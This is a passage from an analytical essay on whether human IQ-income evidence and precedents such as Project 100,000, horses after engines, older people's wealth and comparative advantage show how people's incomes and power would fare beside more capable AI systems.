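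Government is one of those causes. South Korea's income per person is more than 20 times North Korea's, although their people were a single population until 1945. If each IQ point raised income by 6%, it would take a gap of more than 50 points to explain that difference. Countries with good institutions may both become richer and educate their children better, in which case test scores and income would be correlated even if scores had no effect on income.

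Some economists use school tests instead, because international organisations give the same mathematics and science questions to large samples of pupils. *The Role of Cognitive Skills in Economic Development* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2008) found that countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher had grown about two percentage points a year faster over four decades. Over 40 years, that would more than double a country's income relative to the others. But many of the tests took place during or after the growth they were supposed to explain. *A new global policy regime founded on invalid statistics?* (Komatsu and Rappleye, 2017) compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker link.

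## Can differences between people model the gap between people and AI?

A person with an IQ of 130 outscores about 98% of people but typically out-earns only 68% to 82% of them. Grace uses this kind of evidence to reason about AI. If a large lead in ability brings a person only a modest lead in income, an AI system more capable than people might not take a much larger share of income than they do.

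Grace also observes, informally, that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Many people who succeed through their intelligence do so by displaying it, as comedians, songwriters and actors do. Scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. Grace admits that this may just reflect which fields reward only a few winners, and the founders of large software companies are obvious exceptions.

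*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) presents a more formal version of the argument, in which extra intelligence brings less and less benefit. Kording and Marinescu cite a study in which the psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140. The children did reasonably well, but not all of them were very successful, and Terman had rejected two future Nobel prizewinners because they scored too low. Kording and Marinescu also point out that the number of researchers keeps rising while research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year. And computers and communications technology never added more than one percentage point to annual economic growth, although computing power was doubling about every two years.

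Some of this evidence is weak. Two Nobel prizewinners are too few to show much about a test, and researchers may achieve less because the easiest discoveries have already been made, rather than because greater intelligence has stopped helping. But the evidence on individual incomes is much stronger.

### Alice and Bob

Grace calls the stone-age genius from the earlier comparison Alice, and the average American Bob. Bob is more powerful because of his society, not his own mind. Part of his advantage is that he can cooperate with more people. Alice's tribe might occasionally trade with other tribes, while Bob has instant messaging and a global banking system. On this view, human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing by itself, perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. Within one society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

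The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. If the project lasted three years, it used about 300,000 person-years of work. An AI system 100 times as productive as a typical member would have needed about 3,000 years to do it alone. Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect one somewhat superhuman system to outdo a whole society.

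But 100,000 copies of that system could do the same work in 11 days, if the work were all thinking and they could divide it perfectly. Building a bomb also takes uranium and factories, so the real project would take much longer. Even so, Grace's argument applies to a single system, and companies already run many at once. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked 880,000 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

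Grace also mentions an exception. If the hardest math problem that any person can solve has a difficulty of 9, society as a whole can't solve one with a difficulty of 10. The first AI system that can solve it overtakes all of society while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. This has now happened with some problems. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years when an AI model disproved it in 2026.

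The comparison between Alice and Bob is also mostly about absolute position. Bob is far richer than Alice, but he has an average share of his own society's income. Alice may well have had an above-average share of her tribe's food and influence. To learn how ability affects shares, we have to compare people within the same society, as studies of IQ and income do.

### Extending the estimates beyond people

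One could try to turn the analogy into a number by extending the relationship between IQ and income. Each point goes with about 1% more income within a country and 6% more between countries, a difference that Jones calls the "paradox of IQ", according to Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*. In terms of the natural logarithm of income, the two slopes are about 0.01 and 0.06 per point, so:

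income ratio = *e*^(slope × gap in IQ points)

The table applies this to a 100-point gap. Its last row uses the steeper slope from the earlier example, in which a poor country's true average was 12 points higher than measured.

| Comparison | Slope per point | Income ratio at 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| People within a country | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Countries | 0.06 | 403 |
| Countries, if the test data are wrong | 0.10 | 22,026 |

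An AI system 100 points above the average person might therefore earn about as much as three people, or hundreds, or thousands. Compounding 6% per point, instead of adding 0.06 to the logarithm, lowers the middle ratio from 403 to 339, even though the two methods give almost the same answer over 15 points.

It is unclear which slope to use. The shallower slope describes what a person gains by being more able than their neighbours. Jones and Schneider found it among immigrants to the United States, who all worked in the same economy. A single AI system in a company full of people is in a similar position. The steeper slope describes people whose colleagues, suppliers and officials are all more able too, though the data are too poor to show how much of the difference ability causes. AI systems that worked mostly with one another would be more like a country, so the analogy could predict a larger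 gap as they took over more of the work.

Neither slope comes from data anywhere near this range. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a perfect bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion would reach it, so probably nobody alive has. At higher scores, the formula gives absurd answers. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Noahpinion quotes, complains that people talk about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Even at the lower slope, such a system would earn 10^43 times the average income, while the entire world's income is only about eight billion times the average.

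Giving an AI system an IQ test doesn't solve this problem. Jones explains that a single score is useful for people because their mental abilities are correlated. People who are good at arithmetic also tend to have a larger vocabulary and a better memory for lists of numbers. Machines needn't follow this pattern. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no vocabulary. An employer can reasonably guess that a job applicant with a very high score will also learn the job quickly, but the same score from an AI system is much weaker evidence of anything beyond the test.

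### Are people too alike to compare?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people differ too little in intelligence for comparisons between them to be a guide to AI. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he argues that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Both have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was cleverer. Yudkowsky also thinks evolution left a lot of room for improvement. People evolved to hunt and to argue over food, and they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

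Grace replies that people's performance varies a great deal, and uses chess as the main example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap *d* between two players:

weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

If a draw counts as half a win, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 9%, and one rated 2,000 points below can expect the equivalent of about one win in 100,000 games. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. The gap between amateurs and a player who moves at random may be 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from a chess forum. The range of human players is therefore large compared with the gap between amateurs and random play.

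The history of AI gives similar results. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took about 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300 to 2800, world champion level. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AI Impacts also cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's most productive researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive. Yudkowsky has since accepted that AI took longer to cross the human range than he expected.

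Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) asks how Yudkowsky's argument, which sounds like common sense, can fit with decades of slow progress. Harmful mutations may be part of the answer. Each generation has new ones, which natural selection takes time to remove. AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random part of a machine, which often makes it work worse but doesn't show how hard it would be to build a better one. People with nearly identical brains could therefore perform very differently, whether or not much better brains are possible.

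This explanation also weakens the income analogy. If clever people mostly have fewer faults in a shared design, their incomes show the value of having fewer faults, but not what a different design would earn.

AI Impacts deliberately leaves out how far the possible range extends above people, but chess ratings provide one measure. Elo ratings, unlike IQ scores, can cover machines, because machines can play against people and one another. *Just how good are modern chess computers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rating of 3378 for Stockfish 8, the best established engine in 2016. That is 578 points above a champion rated 2800, who could expect to score about 3.5% against it. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that the best person's play is closer to perfect play than to the median person's.

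In a contest, people can lose nearly everything to an opponent that isn't far ahead of them. Grace is right that people differ enormously at chess, and a machine's lead over the best of them can be much smaller than the range between people. But that lead was enough to end human victories. The LessWrong post reports that by 2016, nobody had beaten a top engine in almost a decade.

### When small differences pay enormously

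In some markets, a small lead matters almost as much as it does in chess. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why a few "superstars" can earn most of the income in a profession. This happens when customers won't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and one performer can serve many customers at little extra cost.

For example, listeners might value a performance by one singer at $10 and by another at $9.50. If both sing in halls with 1,000 seats, and more people want to go than there are seats, the better singer earns $10,000 a night and the other $9,500. If they instead sell recordings that cost nothing to copy, the weaker singer can cut the price almost to zero, but listeners will still choose the better singer's recording if it costs less than 50 cents more. With a million listeners, the better singer earns nearly $500,000 and the weaker one almost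 nothing, even though the difference in talent is still only 5%.

A small difference can also be worth a lot when one person's decisions affect a large organisation. The economist Frank imagines a company that earns $10 billion a year and is choosing between two candidates for chief executive. If the slightly better candidate would raise earnings by 3%, choosing them is worth $300 million a year. The same improvement in judgement would be worth $3,000 a year to a shop that earned $100,000.

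Most people in studies of IQ and income have jobs that limit how many people they can serve. A nurse or teacher can look after only so many people, so one who is 5% better can't take over the whole market. But an AI company can sell the same model to millions of customers. The slope between IQ and income in ordinary jobs could therefore greatly underestimate what a small lead would be worth to an AI company.

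However, running a model costs money for each customer, and other companies may have a model just as good. If the two singers were equally talented, neither could charge more than the cost of a copy. Even the winner in the example received only 50 cents for something each listener valued at $10. Customers can gain a lot from a superstar market while the people who used to sell the same service lose their income.

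### How much better than people can AI get?

An AI system can vastly outperform people at a task only if there is room for improvement, which Grace calls "headroom". No machine can beat the best human players at noughts and crosses, because perfect play leads to a draw. Forks may already be 95% as good as a fork can be, so an AI system that designed them twice as fast still couldn't make them twice as good. Grace guesses that most of the important tasks have a lot of headroom, particularly when people use inefficient methods. For instance, Grace finds it useful to imagine flowing water when thinking about macroeconomics, but a mind built for economics might not need the analogy.

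Complex tasks can also have little room for improvement. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow into large prediction errors. If errors doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A cleverer forecaster using the old measurements would gain even less.

Chollet thinks there is a similar limit on intelligence in general. He regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into results, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Eventually the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing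 where to have lunch. This may be because nobody could give much better advice about lunch.

People may also be bad at judging how much better than them it is possible to be. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a parable by Yudkowsky, describes a small-town chess player called Mr Humman who believes he has learned nearly everything important about the game. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master with a rating of at least 2400. He would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance, and he loses badly without understanding why. The parable shows why people who aren't good enough at a task to see the room for improvement can think there is none, though it doesn't show that every task is like chess.

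Forecasting is a better test, because researchers can score people and AI systems on the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

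| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an estimate that software designed for forecasting improves a model's results by as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

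These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, but they don't show a ceiling. AI systems that were about to overtake people would also match them for a while first. The bots closed most of the gap within a year and have improved only slightly since, by an amount that could be chance. If they pull clearly ahead over the next few rounds, the prediction will have been wrong.

Kording and Marinescu propose a limit that applies even if AI systems become much better than people at thinking. Producing things also takes physical equipment, or "effectors", such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. More intelligence makes the excavator less wasteful, but at some point it is working as well as it physically can. In a simple version of their model, *P* is the amount of physical input, *I* is the amount of intelligence, and total output is:

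*Y* = 2 × *P* × *I* / (*P* + *I*)

If *P* stays at 1, raising *I* from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.82. Raising *I* to 100 increases output to only 1.98, and output stays below 2 however high *I* goes. The exact limit depends on numbers chosen here for simplicity. Kording and Marinescu note that the limit would disappear if intelligence could easily replace physical inputs.

This limits how much the economy can grow, but it doesn't protect the income share of people who think for a living. If each input earns what an extra unit adds to output, intelligence receives half of all income when *I* is 1 but only 9% when *I* is 10. People who supplied all the intelligence when *I* was 1 would supply a tenth of it when *I* reached 10, so their share of income would fall from 50% to less than 1% unless they moved into physical work. Most of the income would go to whoever supplied the physical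 inputs.

Smith also argues that AI could transform the economy without being much more intelligent than people. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can write down how to make them, because each employee knows different tricks and may not even notice using them. Smith suggests that companies in other industries could record everything their workers do and have AI find improvements in the data. This requires processing huge amounts of information but doesn't require exceptional intelligence. It could also weaken workers' position, since a company that has recorded their tricks depends on them less.

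### One body and 24 hours a day

Studies of IQ and income compare people who have much in common besides their brains. Each has one body, works for part of the day and thinks at roughly human speed. The total amount of work depends on several things:

work done = copies × hours × speed × quality of the work

Differences in IQ mostly affect the quality of people's work, and to some extent its speed. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI system could run for all 8,760. Even if it were no faster or better than a person, it would do more than four times as much work. At ten times human speed, it would do the work of about 44 people, and 50 copies would do the work of about 2,190.

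The number of AI copies can matter more than how capable each one is. The next table shows the share of all work that AI systems would do, depending on how many there were and how productive each was. The higher productivity figures are the income ratios for a gap of 100 IQ points.

| AI systems per human worker | Equal to a person | 2.7 times a person | 403 times a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.6% | 80% |
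| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

Which slope is right greatly affects AI's share of the work if there is one AI system for every 100 workers, but hardly matters if there are 100 AI systems for every worker, because they would then do 99% of the work even if they were no more capable than people. AI's share of income could be smaller than its share of work, since more AI work would lower the price of that work, and some of it might be worth very little.

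AI is also getting cheaper much faster than the number of workers is growing. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. If that continued for five years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much AI work. Over the same period, the US population would grow by less than about 5%, and the country's stock of other capital by perhaps 18%.

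The analogy works best for a system that companies can't copy cheaply. If running an AI adviser cost as much as a senior executive's salary, and there was only enough hardware for a few, these advisers might have an advantage like that of very able people. They would be valuable, but others would still have to do most of the work. Grace's evidence is good reason to doubt that such advisers would quickly gain a large share of the world's income just by being cleverer than everyone else.

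Human incomes also reflect rights that everyone shares. A person with an IQ of 130 may earn more than a neighbour with an IQ of 100, but can't legally take the neighbour's house or force them to work. Both can vote, and taxes and public schools make their incomes more equal. The link between IQ and income is therefore modest partly because the law protects less able people, and it might have been much stronger without that protection.

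AI systems have fewer rights than people. Grace points out that people could refuse to let them own property, vote or receive wages, which would make it harder for them to turn ability into power. But these restrictions wouldn't stop people from owning AI systems and keeping what the systems earn. The studies of IQ and income don't include anyone who owned a million workers as able as themselves, so they can't show how unequal people's incomes might become.

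## How have less able parties fared beside more able ones?

Studies of IQ and income mostly measure what people gain by being more able than others, but people would be less able than AI. "Less able" here means only that they would do worse at tasks someone wants done. The closest precedents are groups whose work employers value little or who struggle to defend what they own.

### Work among people with intellectual disabilities

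An intellectual disability is a lasting difficulty with reasoning, learning and everyday skills that begins in childhood. National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25* (2026), a survey of Americans who use state disability services, found that 17% had a paid job in the community. Of those who didn't, 45% wanted one. *Competitive Integrated Employment* (DuBois, Hiersteiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four in five people in the survey had an intellectual disability. Only 5% had a job that paid at least the minimum wage in a workplace shared with people without disabilities.

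People who had an individual job without publicly funded support worked about 14 hours a week for $13.42 an hour, or roughly $9,900 a year. Most jobs were in shops, food service and cleaning.

The survey leaves out people who manage without services. *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment of Young Adults with Cognitive Disabilities* (Chiswick, Corman and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider group, Americans aged 21 to 49 who report serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions. In 2023, 49% of them had a job, compared with 83% of people without disabilities. Their employment rate was 33% in 2008, though some of the rise may have come from more people with milder difficulties reporting them.

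Whether someone has a job depends on more than their ability. In South Dakota, 35% of service users had a paid community job, compared with 6% in New Jersey and Hawaii. States differ in whom they serve, but probably not by enough to explain a sixfold gap, so local services and employers' attitudes must matter too.

### Pay below the minimum wage

Since 1938, US law has let employers with a special certificate pay less than the minimum wage to workers whose disability reduces their output. According to Yin, Seo and Vu's *The labor market effects of subminimum wage elimination*, employers find the local wage for experienced workers without disabilities, time the disabled worker's output, and reduce the wage in proportion. If the local wage is $15 an hour and someone produces a fifth as much as an experienced worker, the employer pays $3. Nearly half of the workers under these certificates earned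 less than $3.50 an hour, and about a tenth earned $1 or less.

The number of workers with disabilities employed under Section 14(c) certificates, which let employers pay them less than the minimum wage, fell from about 424,000 in 2001 to 40,579 in 2024, according to the Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025). In December 2024, the department proposed ending the certificates, but it withdrew the plan seven months later, mainly because it doubted it had the authority. Supporters of the plan called the practice discriminatory, while opponents said some people would have no work without it. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill on the certificates along party lines, the Council for Exceptional Children (2026) reported. The National Council on Disability (2026), a federal advisory agency, had warned that the bill could expand their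 use.

Fifteen states have passed their own bans or limits on subminimum pay for workers with disabilities. Yin and colleagues found that these laws cut the number of people on subminimum pay by about 2,000 per state within two years, without a significant fall in employment among people with disabilities. But so few people with disabilities work for subminimum pay that many of those workers could have lost their jobs without noticeably changing the total. Chiswick and colleagues found that each extra dollar on the ordinary minimum wage reduced employment among adults with cognitive disabilities by 2.5% to 5.1%, and had no significant effect on people without disabilities.

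These results don't point to a level of ability below which nobody will buy a person's work. An employer compares the following:

gain from hiring = value of the work − pay − cost of extra support

Suppose someone's work is worth $9 an hour and the extra supervision they need costs $4. An employer could pay them up to $5, so a minimum wage of $7.25 rules out the job. If the state pays for the supervision, the employer can pay up to $9 and the job becomes possible. Whether someone can be hired therefore depends on the law and on who pays for support, as well as on what the person can do. Public money supported 44% of the individual jobs in the 2024–25 survey.

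But paid work may not pay enough to live on. A full-time job at $3.50 an hour brings in about $7,000 a year. Nearly half of the people surveyed lived with parents or other relatives. Chiswick and colleagues report that more than half of young adults with cognitive disabilities have Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Family and public benefits do more to protect their standard of living than their wages do. People can also be secure but have less influence, since 49% of those surveyed had a legal guardian, who can make some decisions for them.

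As AI grows more capable, kinship would still help a person whose relatives owned valuable property, but it wouldn't help humanity as a whole, because AI systems aren't our relatives. Government benefits are a more promising protection. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every rich country makes large transfers to disabled, destitute and elderly people, although employers don't value their work highly. They see no law of nature that would stop such transfers from continuing indefinitely. They also describe the opposing worry that welfare states grew up when elites needed workers and may not outlast that need.

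The share of income needed to support others also depends on how many people need support. If 95 people with an income of 1 each support five others at half that income, they give up 2.6% of their income. If five owners receive the same total income and support the other 95 at the same level, they give up half. In an economy ten times as large, the owners would give up only 5%. The 95 would then live no worse than benefit recipients do now, but they would have only 5% of total income.

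### The US military's minimum score

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 1145.01* (2013), the US military normally rejects anyone who scores below the 10th percentile on its entrance test, the Armed Forces Qualification Test. That cutoff is equivalent to an IQ of about 81. The United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) also limits recruits who score between the 10th and 30th percentiles to 4% of each service's annual intake, or up to 20% with the defence secretary's approval.

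The military accepts lower scores when it needs more people, which suggests that an organisation with every kind of job does have useful work for people below this minimum. During the Second World War, the minimum was at times as low as the 6th percentile, an IQ of about 77 (Warne, 2026, *Reassessing Project 100,000*). When recruits were scarce more recently, the Army and Navy set up courses to raise applicants' scores (Congressional Research Service, *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses*). In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that both services had been counting scores earned after these courses instead of the original ones (Army Times, 2025). By the original scores, more than 10% of their recruits were in the restricted group, according to 19FortyFive.

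Project 100,000 was the largest test of lower recruitment standards. Between October 1966 and December 1971, the US military admitted 341,127 men it would previously have rejected, 91% of them because of their test scores. Their median IQ was 83. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, believed that good teaching would reveal hidden ability and lift the men out of poverty.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
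|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Then passed training for a job | 90% | 96% |
| Court-martialled within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the fourth rank or higher within about two years | 67% | 82% |

Most of the men did acceptable work, largely because the military gave them simpler jobs, such as cook, supply clerk or infantryman. In an Army study of four jobs, men with low scores were worse at practical tasks immediately after training than men with higher scores. The low-scoring cooks and tank crewmen caught up after five years or more, but the repairmen and supply specialists never did. The men did badly at harder jobs. When the Navy tried to train 30 of them to repair aircraft frames, with extra time and help, six (20%) failed, compared with the usual 1.2%.

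The Belfer Center reports that the men needed up to four times as much training time as others, depending on the task. Suppose a recruit serves for 104 weeks and takes four times as long to train. If the course normally takes four weeks, the military gets 88 weeks of work from him instead of 100. If it normally takes 20 weeks, the military gets 24 instead of 84. A slow learner can therefore be well worth hiring for a simple job but not for a complicated one.

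Warne finds the evidence on deaths among Project 100,000 men unresolved, though the project has a reputation for sending vulnerable men to die. In one sample of Marines, 4.8% of Project 100,000 men died, compared with 4.2% of others, a difference that could be due to chance. At 24, veterans of the project earned about 7% to 13% more than similar men who hadn't served. But in a 1986–87 follow-up, project veterans in full-time work earned 28% less per hour than non-veterans, and 16% of project veterans were unemployed, compared with 3% of non-veterans. The men weren't randomly assigned to the project, so military service may not have caused these differences in earnings and employment.

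The men kept their jobs because putting them in simple work freed higher-scoring men, who were in short supply, for complicated work. This is an example of comparative advantage, in which it makes sense to give people the work they are relatively least bad at, even if others do all of it better. A company can copy an AI system, which the Army couldn't do with its best mechanics, so people working beside AI would be useful in this way only while the hardware to run more copies remained scarce or expensive.

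### Older people and their wealth

Older people, unlike the groups above, hold a large share of wealth. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, median household net worth was $39,000 when the head of the household was under 35, about $410,000 at ages 65 to 74, and about $336,000 at 75 and over. The Federal Reserve estimates that Americans aged 70 and over are about 12% of the population and hold roughly 30% of household wealth, or around $50 trillion.

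Older people hold their wealth even though speed of thought, memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems decline on average with age. Knowledge and vocabulary last longer. Some people take advantage of the decline. According to the FBI, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, in about 147,000 complaints that averaged roughly $33,000 each. That average is about a twelfth of the typical wealth of a household aged 65 to 74, though some victims lose far more.

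For older people as a group, however, fraud losses are small compared with their wealth. The Federal Trade Commission's highest estimate of those losses in 2024, including the many frauds that victims never report, was about $80 billion. That is less than 0.2% of what people aged 70 and over own. Losing 0.2% a year would take about 350 years to halve their wealth, if nothing else changed.

The law provides much of this security. Courts can cancel a contract if one party couldn't understand it. People can use a power of attorney to let a relative manage their money if they no longer can. US brokers may delay a withdrawal when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older client, and banks that report such suspicions have some protection from lawsuits. Older people's votes also help. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those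 aged 18 to 24, and politicians are reluctant to cut older people's pensions.

Owning assets also takes little ability. A retired person with shares in 500 companies can collect dividends without outthinking anyone, because the companies' staff do the work. This is the most encouraging precedent for people living alongside AI, since it shows that owners can keep their wealth among people who think faster than they do.

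Two of the protections older people have among more able younger people might not extend to humans beside more capable AI. Younger people have two reasons to respect older people's property: they expect to grow old, and many hope to inherit. An AI system would have neither reason. Older people are also protected because most people able to cheat them don't want to, and because police officers, judges and bank staff are at least as capable as the typical fraudster. People could keep similar protection beside AI only if AI systems at least as capable as the dishonest ones worked reliably on their behalf.

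### Horses after the engine

Horses did much of the heavy work of the 19th century. Steam engines at first increased the demand for them, because goods that travelled by rail still had to be carted to and from the station. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924, after cars, lorries and tractors had arrived, it was below two million. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960.

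According to Clark, horses could always have found work at some wage, but eventually that wage wouldn't have paid for their feed. Suppose a horse costs $10 a day to keep and can deliver goods over 20 miles a day. If a lorry does the same work for 30 cents a mile, the horse's work is worth $6 a day, so its owner loses $4 a day by keeping it. Horse feed also took up about a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could use to grow food for people instead.

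The comparison with people holds so far, because nothing guarantees that a person's work will be worth more than the cost of their food and housing. The number of horses also rose at first, so growing demand for human work alongside AI wouldn't show that the demand will last.

Comparing human workers with horses is a better guide to wages than to total income, because horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. A person whose work earned $6 a day and whose living costs were $10 could make up the other $4 from shares, a pension or a relative. Horses had only what their owners chose to spend on them, and the owners also decided how many to breed, so horses had almost no protection apart from their usefulness. The comparison fits best for a person without savings in a country that pays no benefits.

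Horses did find one new role. The United States has more than six million today, kept mostly for riding, racing and company. People pay for them because they want a horse, not because it is the cheapest form of transport.

### Other species

Writers on AI risk often argue that people triumphed over other animals by being more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would triumph over people in the same way. Grace disputes this because species exist at every level of intelligence, yet elephants don't rule gnats or obviously control more of the environment than gnats do. Grace attributes people's power to the culture they share, as in the comparison between Alice and Bob.

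The gnats are a weak example because elephants and gnats want few of the same things. Large wild mammals need land that people also want, and they have fared much worse. The biologists Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that people and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals. Whether intelligence or culture gave people this advantage matters little here, because AI systems can learn from human culture and share what they learn with one another.

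Animals that survive in large numbers beside people mostly do so because they are useful, as cattle are, or because they don't compete with people for anything important. Chimpanzees depend on reserves and on laws that people made and can change. They have their own alliances and territories, but people never had to recognise those arrangements to live or trade with each other. Today's AI systems, by contrast, are entering an economy that already has human courts, contracts and property records. That gives people a better starting position than any other species had, as long as AI systems need those institutions or can't avoid them.

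### Companies that outperform people

A large company can do things that no person could do alone, such as design and build an airliner. Grace takes the argument that AI systems would gradually gain control of the future and replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". Companies also pursue goals, their goals differ from those of most people, and they seek power. The argument would then imply that companies will take control of the future from people. Grace thinks the argument identifies real problems with companies, but few people regard companies as a threat to humanity's existence.

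People have kept their position beside companies mainly because people own the companies. When a company becomes more productive, the extra profit belongs to its shareholders, who can also vote to replace its directors. People who own no shares benefit only as customers or workers, or through taxes. Companies already have several legal powers that AI systems lack, such as owning property, signing contracts and paying lobbyists, but they can't vote in elections.

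One could object that companies are safer than AI systems because they consist of people, are less intelligent, or pursue their goals less consistently. Grace answers that the argument about AI would then have to include these differences instead of relying on superior ability alone.

The first difference matters most in deciding whether the precedent applies to AI. A company's directors can't do much without employees, who may refuse an order, resign or report a crime. Most employees also have families, savings and votes outside the company. Shareholders usually know far less about a business than its managers do, so they rely on auditors and courts staffed by people who can understand what the managers did. If AI systems replaced the managers and employees, people could still own the company and receive its profits, but they would lose the protection of its dependence on human staff. They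 would also need a way to tell whether the AI systems were still running it for them.

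## What would people be paid once AI can do every job?

In most economic models of a world where AI can do every job, people would still earn something, but their share of total income would shrink towards zero. The models differ on how much people would earn. Economists have asked whether wages could fall below what people need to live on, just as the work horses could do was eventually worth less than their feed. Critics say the models ignore how much people would pay to have other people do things for them.

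### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Comparative advantage gave the men of Project 100,000 useful work, and it can make trade worthwhile even for someone who is worse at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour on one of two tasks:

| Output in one hour | Designs | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is better at both giving lessons and making designs, but it could make five designs in the time it takes to give one lesson, while the person could make only one in the time they take to give a lesson. The person should therefore give lessons and trade them for designs. Any rate between one and five designs per lesson leaves both sides better off than not trading.

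The person can't charge more than the value of five designs for an hour of lessons, because above that price the AI system's owner would have the system give the lessons instead. The system makes five designs in three minutes, so the person can earn no more in an hour than the system earns in three minutes. If the system rents for $200 an hour, that is $10. If the rent falls to $2 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents, although their comparative advantage in lessons hasn't changed.

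*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes the same point. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that people gain enough to buy food or keep their share of income. With one AI system and one person, the person's lesson is worth at most 5 designs out of a total output worth 105, or nearly 5%. With 1,000 AI systems, the lesson is worth at most 0.005% of output.

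### Pay measured in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy in which pay has a similar limit. People or computers can do each kind of work:

work done = human work + compute used / *α*

Compute is the computing capacity for running AI. *α* is the amount of compute needed to replace one person at a given kind of work, and it is infinite for work that AI can't do. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every kind of work, and assumes that compute keeps growing. He includes physical work by counting the energy that machines need as part of compute.

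Restrepo then separates essential ("bottleneck") work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless essential work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

AI would eventually do all the essential work, at least alongside people. If only people produced energy while AI did everything else, energy would become relatively scarcer as compute grew, until it was worth using some of the compute to produce energy. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because in the standard two-country example only one country has to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

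Once AI can do all the essential work, a person who does work worth 100 units of compute simply frees 100 units for something else. Output then depends on a sum:

output = *A* × (compute + human work measured in compute)

Here *A* is the extra output from one more unit of compute. Restrepo calls the human part compute-equivalent units. The formula applies when all work is essential. Any supplementary work that people keep adds a further, limited amount.

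Pay stops rising with growth once the work of people and computers is added together rather than multiplied. For example, an economy might have 100 people and two equally important tasks. Before AGI, only people can do one task, and computers do the other. Output is the square root of the product of the two amounts of work, and replacing one person takes 100 units of compute.

| Compute | Output without AGI | Pay per person without AGI | Output with AGI | Pay per person with AGI | Labour share with AGI |
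|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 50 | 50,500 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 500 | 5,000,500 | 5 | 0.01% |

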